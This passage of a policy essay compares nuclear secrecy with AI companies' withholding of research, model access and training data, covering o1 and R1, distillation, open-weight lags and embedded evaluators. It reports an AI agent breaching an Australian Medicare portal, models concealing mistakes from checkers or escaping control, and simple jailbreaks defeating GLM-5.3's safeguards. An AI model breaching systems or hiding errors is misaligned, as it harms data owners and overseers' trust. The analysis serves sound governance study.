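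The nuclear record does not fit Kantrowitz's timetable very well. The commission was hiding experiments from lawyers within two months of opening, too soon for its habits to have decayed. But his practical advice doesn't depend on the decay. The benefit of a secret usually shrinks as rivals work it out, so even if the harm from keeping it stays constant, that harm will eventually exceed the benefit. Somebody then has to notice and release the information, and ACHRE found that officials often gave too little thought to when a secret would stop mattering.

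Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy from 1993 to 1997, did more than anyone else to clear the backlog. She released a complete list of American nuclear tests, the size of the plutonium and highly enriched uranium stocks, and most of the secret research on one approach to fusion. She also disclosed the plutonium injections, after an aide warned her that an Albuquerque newspaper was about to publish an investigation. One columnist called her first press conference the most devastating attack on American national security since Pearl Harbor.

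Steven Aftergood, who watched O'Leary's openness initiative from close by, thinks Wellerstein's book gives it too little credit. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, he calls the initiative the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since the Smyth Report, and concludes that choosing an official who believes in openness matters more than rewriting the regulations. He also notes that plenty of the secret material was of no interest to anyone, and that everyone agreed some of it should stay secret. But he accepts Wellerstein's view that the initiative's lasting effect was limited. O'Leary's successors could not take back what she had released, but otherwise they behaved much more like her predecessors.

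## Feasibility leaks and withholding in AI

Some of the nuclear secrets that O'Leary released in the 1990s were almost fifty years old. AI companies' secrets age much faster, because rivals often match a new result within months, even if the first company to get it never explains how.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an early example. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recounts how a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, though little about it was public. Ho suggests that a "four minute mile" effect may explain this, in which one laboratory's breakthrough shows others that they can do it too, and that would be a feasibility leak. His other example is the reasoning model, whose history is documented well enough to examine closely.

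### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. On average, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics exam, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

OpenAI showed users a summary of the model's reasoning but not the reasoning itself. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the model's thoughts among the company's reasons. OpenAI wanted to check the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation, for example. This would work only if it did not train the model to make that reasoning presentable, and it did not want to show users the unpolished text. That is a fair reason to keep the text from the public, but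 OpenAI could still have shown it to vetted outside researchers, so competition probably mattered a good deal.

The announcement still gave competitors useful information. OpenAI wrote that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for the attempts that succeed. Two charts showed accuracy rising as OpenAI used more computing power for this training and as the model worked longer on each problem. Competitors therefore learned that such a model could be built, roughly how to build it, and that more computing power kept improving the results. In 1945, the world learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could be built, and from the Smyth Report, six days later, roughly how.

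On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that solved 79.8 percent of the problems on the same exam. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) also describes the model's training.

DeepSeek started from V3, its general-purpose language model, and first made a trial version called R1-Zero. At each step of training, the model got 32 questions with answers that a program could check, such as mathematics problems, and wrote 16 answers to each. The program gave each answer a reward for being right and another for being in the required format. The training method then compared each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the other 15 answers to the same question:

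A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and count only the reward for correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every A is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

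R1-Zero's score on the exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during this training, without any examples of good reasoning to copy. DeepSeek did use thousands of examples for R1 itself, partly because R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. OpenAI had hidden its model's reasoning, but a competitor could get a similar result with little more than questions and an answer key.

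Much of this came from DeepSeek's own work rather than from OpenAI. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had published the method of comparing answers within a group. It also had a strong model to start from, V3. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, which combines several benchmarks into one score, puts V3 almost level with GPT-4o in December 2024, at 94.1 against 95.5.

Another possible explanation is distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. This can transfer an ability even if the developer doesn't know how the first model acquired it. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Scientific American, 2025) cites media reports suggesting that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had done this. DeepSeek told the referees of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Outsiders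 can't check, because DeepSeek has not published its training data, and recent web pages include some ChatGPT output, so any model trained on them will have learned from it. But o1's raw reasoning would have been the most useful thing to copy, and OpenAI had hidden it. This probably denied rivals a faster route to a reasoning model, but they could still develop one without it.

The remaining explanation is the announcement of o1. DeepSeek had the means to build a reasoning model in the autumn of 2024, and the nuclear record suggests that a feasibility leak helps most when a rival already has nearly everything else. Several other laboratories also released reasoning models within months of o1, some of them with several times less computing power, and it is unlikely that they had all been about to do so anyway. Most likely, o1 showed laboratories with promising but unproven projects which one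 to invest in. This may have saved DeepSeek some months, but it can't have saved the years that an unprepared company would have needed.

R1 then had more influence on research methods than o1 could have, because DeepSeek had explained how R1 worked. One researcher told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired, in some way, almost all the work in 2025 on reinforcement learning in language models.

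### What a short lag can and cannot show

Several groups measure how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, which companies let people use but not download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day that a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison using its own index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimate the gap in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* pools 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

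| Ability | Estimate by | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| General, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot), December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| General, best American open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo), December 2026 | Raschka | 177 days |
| General, average from January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
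| Cybersecurity, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Various, public questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Various, private questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between scores on public and private questions suggests that some open-weight models owe part of their scores to training on the tests. The figures also exclude anything closed laboratories have not released. Raschka notes that these laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so open-weight models probably lag further behind than the figures show.

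These short lags don't prove that AI companies give away whatever they announce. Moonshot made Kimi's weights public 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, reached the same score. The lag had grown to 93 days by December because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length for a training run, so a company that started one on hearing about Fable 5.1 would still have been training when Kimi came out. Moonshot must already have been well into developing Kimi when Fable 5.1 was announced, though it may have learned from earlier models.

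Companies can also reach the same result at about the same time because they read the same papers, hire from one another and buy similar chips. In 1939 and 1940, scientists in four countries independently concluded that a reactor would run with the right moderator, without any announcement to follow.

Distillation, which has no nuclear equivalent, also shortens the lag. Unlike a feasibility leak, it gives the rival part of the ability itself. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on its models' outputs. Distillation doesn't take much text. Epoch AI gives about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) as enough to distill R1, and thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's models. A distilled copy with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent of the AIME problems, not far below R1, though one with 1.5 billion solved only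 28.9 percent. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company get close to the leaders with several times less computing power.

Cybersecurity allows a rough comparison between knowing that an AI ability exists and having access to it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and build complete attacks on its own, but let only selected organizations use it, so rivals knew about the ability without having the model's outputs. Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, at least on Epoch AI's two measures. We would expect this if using a model helps rivals more than hearing about it. But two figures from different tests can't settle the question, and the gap in cybersecurity could have other causes.

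Stronger evidence of a feasibility leak would be a rival changing its plans after an announcement. Reasoning models are the closest example, because many companies released one soon after the first. For most other advances, any mixture of these causes could explain a lag of a few months.

### Three ways to withhold

AI companies now withhold research papers, access to models, and parts of the training data. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers to protect its competitive position. OpenAI had gone further in March 2023, when its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety.

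The nearest nuclear counterpart is Breit's committee, which also read papers before publication and held some back. But Breit controlled what a whole country's physicists published, and he sent the withheld papers to other people working on the subject. A company's embargo keeps a paper from everyone outside the company, including academics who could check it, and doesn't restrict what other companies publish. The company can still read their papers, which is the advantage Szilard wanted to use against Joliot in 1939. Epoch AI points out that the big laboratories still follow the academic literature, and that ideas flow to them as well as from them.

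Six months is also longer than most of the estimated lags for general ability. If those lags indicate how fast ideas spread, a competitor will often work out the main point of a paper before the embargo ends. The author would then lose the credit, which is what Joliot feared, and the company would gain a few months at most.

Restricted access is easier to defend on grounds of safety. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, explains that the company limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders to give them a head start. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, that could also build complete attacks. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between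 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic has an interest in making a free competitor look dangerous, but the US government's AI testing center had also singled out GLM-5.3 for its cyber abilities.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had argued in June that freely available models were making such restrictions pointless. He was right that the restrictions could not last. But even a few months' head start is useful if people use it to repair software, because the flaws they fix stay fixed. Unlike most nuclear secrets, the restriction had a definite purpose and a natural end.

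Anthropic kept this arrangement for the newest version, describing Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This resembles the colored badges at Los Alamos and has the same weakness, because it depends on choosing the right people, and Los Alamos admitted Klaus Fuchs, who was well qualified but spying for the Soviet Union.

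Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. But a capable model can evidently work out much of what it wasn't taught. Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 81 percent on a hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent without the removal. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the new model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement it would otherwise have made.

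Removing dangerous material before releasing a model's weights is closest to what Smyth did when he left implosion out of his book. The physicists in Pennsylvania worked out implosion again within about a year, and anyone who downloads Kimi's weights can try to put the missing material back by training the model further. Moonshot's two scores give an idea of how much that might help them. But attackers without the skill or money to retrain the model will have a slightly less useful tool, and removing the material is one of the few precautions that still work after the weights are released.

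Companies often give both safety and commercial reasons for withholding, so it is hard to tell the two apart from their statements. Looking at whom a company keeps out and what it gives up can help. DeepMind's reported embargo keeps out harmless readers along with competitors, and the company gives up little, which suggests a commercial motive. Moonshot accepted a lower score on a test that customers might look at. Anthropic turned away some paying customers for Mythos but gave access to the people best placed to repair software, which suggests a safety motive. However, limiting access also makes distillation harder, so Anthropic would have had some reason to do it even without safety concerns.

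### Outsiders who can see inside

Companies that publish less could ask outsiders to look at what they withhold. Anthropic announced such an arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). It gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, much the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

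OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms serve roughly the same purpose as Smyth's release rules, but a company's "confidential" is a much looser test than whether a rival could discover something within a year. It could cover a training method that competitors would want, or a test result that is merely embarrassing. The Atomic Energy Commission kept its report on the plutonium injections secret partly because it feared a lawsuit, which a rule against helping an enemy would not have justified. "Narrow" is a better term, but someone still has to define it.

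Evaluators could protect themselves by insisting on the right to tell readers when a redaction has changed what their report appears to show. Readers of the Smyth Report got no such notice. It would reveal very little to a rival, who would learn only that the company has a secret and surely assumed that already. The public would know not to rely on the published conclusion.

Delays in reporting matter more for AI than they would have for a bomb. If OpenAI asks evaluators to hold their report for three months and they agree, companies with far weaker safeguards may be giving away an equally capable model by the time the report appears. A warning is most useful while only one company has the model and can still decide what to do with it.

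Companies also disclose figures themselves. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, measured by perplexity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a model that always gives it one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

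Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He thought limits on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, because perplexity wouldn't capture the resulting gains.

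A perplexity figure is a little like v, the number of neutrons per fission that Szilard tried hard to hide, because it is short and means something only to specialists. A competitor who sees that Anthropic has reached a certain value learns that it is possible, and may find it easier to justify the expense of trying. But the figure doesn't reveal the method, and the competitor could probably already estimate it from using the models. The benefit of publishing could be larger than this harm, because companies can hardly agree to a limit if none of them will reveal its own figure. Kaplan's objections are about whether perplexity is the right number, and they apply even if publishing it is perfectly safe.

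### Three months without a warning

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance system. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

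The effects were minor partly because of luck. The people responsible for the portal did not know about the breach for about three months, so they could not investigate it, look for similar ones or decide whether to tell patients. At Oak Ridge in 1944, the people who could have prevented an accident also did not know of the danger, but there the Army at least had a secret to protect. A private message to the Australian government would not have helped any competitor build a better agent, so protecting a dangerous technology can't justify the delay, whatever caused it.

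### What an employee could disclose

Someone at an AI company who thinks the public should know about a danger could disclose that it exists, how serious it is, or how to cause it.

Revealing that a danger exists helps a rival only if the danger is also an ability that somebody wants. If a researcher reveals that a model can break into hospital networks without help, every criminal group with a decent model learns that this is worth trying. If she reveals that a model concealed its mistakes from the people checking its work, competitors learn nothing they would want to copy, and they may look for the same fault in their own models. Warnings about models that escape control are therefore usually much safer to publish than warnings about misuse. Either kind becomes safer to publish once the news is out; after GLM-5.3, for example, nobody learned much from hearing that a model can build a cyberattack.

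The public also needs to know how serious the danger is, because almost any technology is dangerous to some extent. That requires some idea of how often an attack works, what it costs and how many people it could harm. An attacker would want the same figures. In Epoch AI's list of its studies, *Open-weight models*, the entry for an October 2026 report puts the cost of turning a security fix for the Firefox browser into a working attack at roughly $1,000. Firefox's developers need that figure to decide how quickly to send out updates, but a criminal can use it to budget for an attack. An employee who is worried about this could give a range such as "thousands of dollars, and falling", which is nearly as useful to a voter as the exact price.

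The method is the part of a warning that helps rivals most and the general public least, but it may also be what makes the warning believable. An anonymous employee who says only that something terrible is possible is in the same position as Szilard in February 1939, when his letter reached Paris with no evidence that anyone else in New York agreed with him. If she adds enough detail for experts to check, she may be publishing the method. If her company sues her for revealing its secrets, the suit confirms that she was right, as the government's suit did for Morland.

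An evaluator inside the company could warn the public without revealing the method. He could examine the method, decide whether the employee who raised the concern is right, and, if she is, tell the public that the danger exists and roughly how serious it is. This requires a rule that employees may speak to him freely, and redaction terms that let the company remove the method from his report but not the conclusion.

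But keeping the method secret may protect less as models improve. In the Firefox study, the developers had published the fixes before users received them in an update. A fix shows where the flaw was, much as a censor's cuts show where the secrets are, but turning that clue into an attack used to take a skilled person some time. GLM-5.3 did it for six releases of the browser. If a model can work out the method with little effort, disclosing only that something is possible, and roughly where to look, gives away more than it would have in 1945.

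### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz lists the usual objections to the comparison, but argues that it is still worth making because it can be useful without supplying a policy to copy. It can provide concepts, show what is likely to fail, and make ambitious proposals seem less outlandish. Sometimes the differences between the two technologies are also instructive.

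This is reasonable, but her selection favors it. She included only works that use the nuclear case to learn something about AI, which people who think the comparison is useless seldom write, and left out those that discuss the analogy without recommending anything. Her review shows how people use the analogy, but is weaker evidence that they are right to use it. She also reports that there is only one nuclear history to learn from and that nobody can rerun it with different decisions. More papers would not remove these limits.

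Two of the works she reviews express particular doubts about secrecy. Ord concluded that even with security as good as at Los Alamos, important ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind, so a company should not put off its safety research until just before it builds something dangerous. Current lags support his conclusion, since a company that planned to stop and make its model safe once it was in the lead might have three months to do so. Zaidi and Dafoe worry that secrecy damages an organization's own deliberations and the trust it needs for cooperation.

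Some leakage might help to keep the peace. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, describe a situation in which countries hold back because each could sabotage the others' AI projects. This situation would require security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for governments to see one another's progress. They doubt that it would be stable, and the required level of security sounds hard to achieve. Nobody in 1945 thought of weak security at Los Alamos as a safeguard, though the spies did reduce Soviet uncertainty about what the Americans had.

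In AI, advanced chips come fairly close to playing the role of uranium. Only a few companies can make them, and nobody can train a leading model without them. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Ho thinks efficiency and copying probably can't make up for such a gap. This fits the nuclear record, in which a lack of materials and industry held countries back more than ignorance did.

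But chips are harder to restrict than uranium. A company that can't buy them can smuggle them or rent time on somebody else's over the internet. They also give off no radiation for an inspector to detect, as Sastry and colleagues (2024) point out in one of the works that Hatz reviews. A tenfold shortage of computing power has left the Chinese companies some months behind, while a uranium shortage of that size could keep a country from having a bomb at all. The companies' lag might grow if export controls hold and the leaders' own models speed up their research.

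Controlling chips also does little to contain a model once somebody has released or stolen its weights. Training takes a huge amount of computing power, but copying the weights costs almost nothing, and running the model takes far less computing power than training it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Somebody who steals a model's weights has the finished product, whereas a spy who stole every document at Hanford would still have had no plutonium. A lack of tacit knowledge slowed Pakistan and Iraq, but it would hardly slow the thief, because the weights already contain the results of that skill. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues saw no direct nuclear parallel for this risk. The risk makes protecting weights more worthwhile than protecting most nuclear documents was, and a failure to protect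 them much harder to repair. Barnett and Scher list how to secure both weights and algorithmic secrets among their open research questions.

Broad secrecy would be more disruptive for AI than it was for bomb design, because AI has many civilian uses. No business depended on public knowledge of how to assemble a bomb, but the same AI model writes software, finds flaws in it and helps criminals exploit them. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 is useful to defenders as well. A rule like the born-secret doctrine, applied to everything that makes models more capable, would cover much of the AI industry. Restrictions on particular abilities are more promising, though the Moonshot example suggests that an ability can be hard to remove from a model that is good at related tasks.

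The Manhattan Project also belonged to a single government, which had no customers. That government could have kept the bomb secret for some years, as the Franck committee suggested. Private companies lead AI, and they can't sell a capability without revealing it. Investors want to see it even earlier. When OpenAI published o1's exam scores to advertise the model, the scores also revealed that such performance was feasible.
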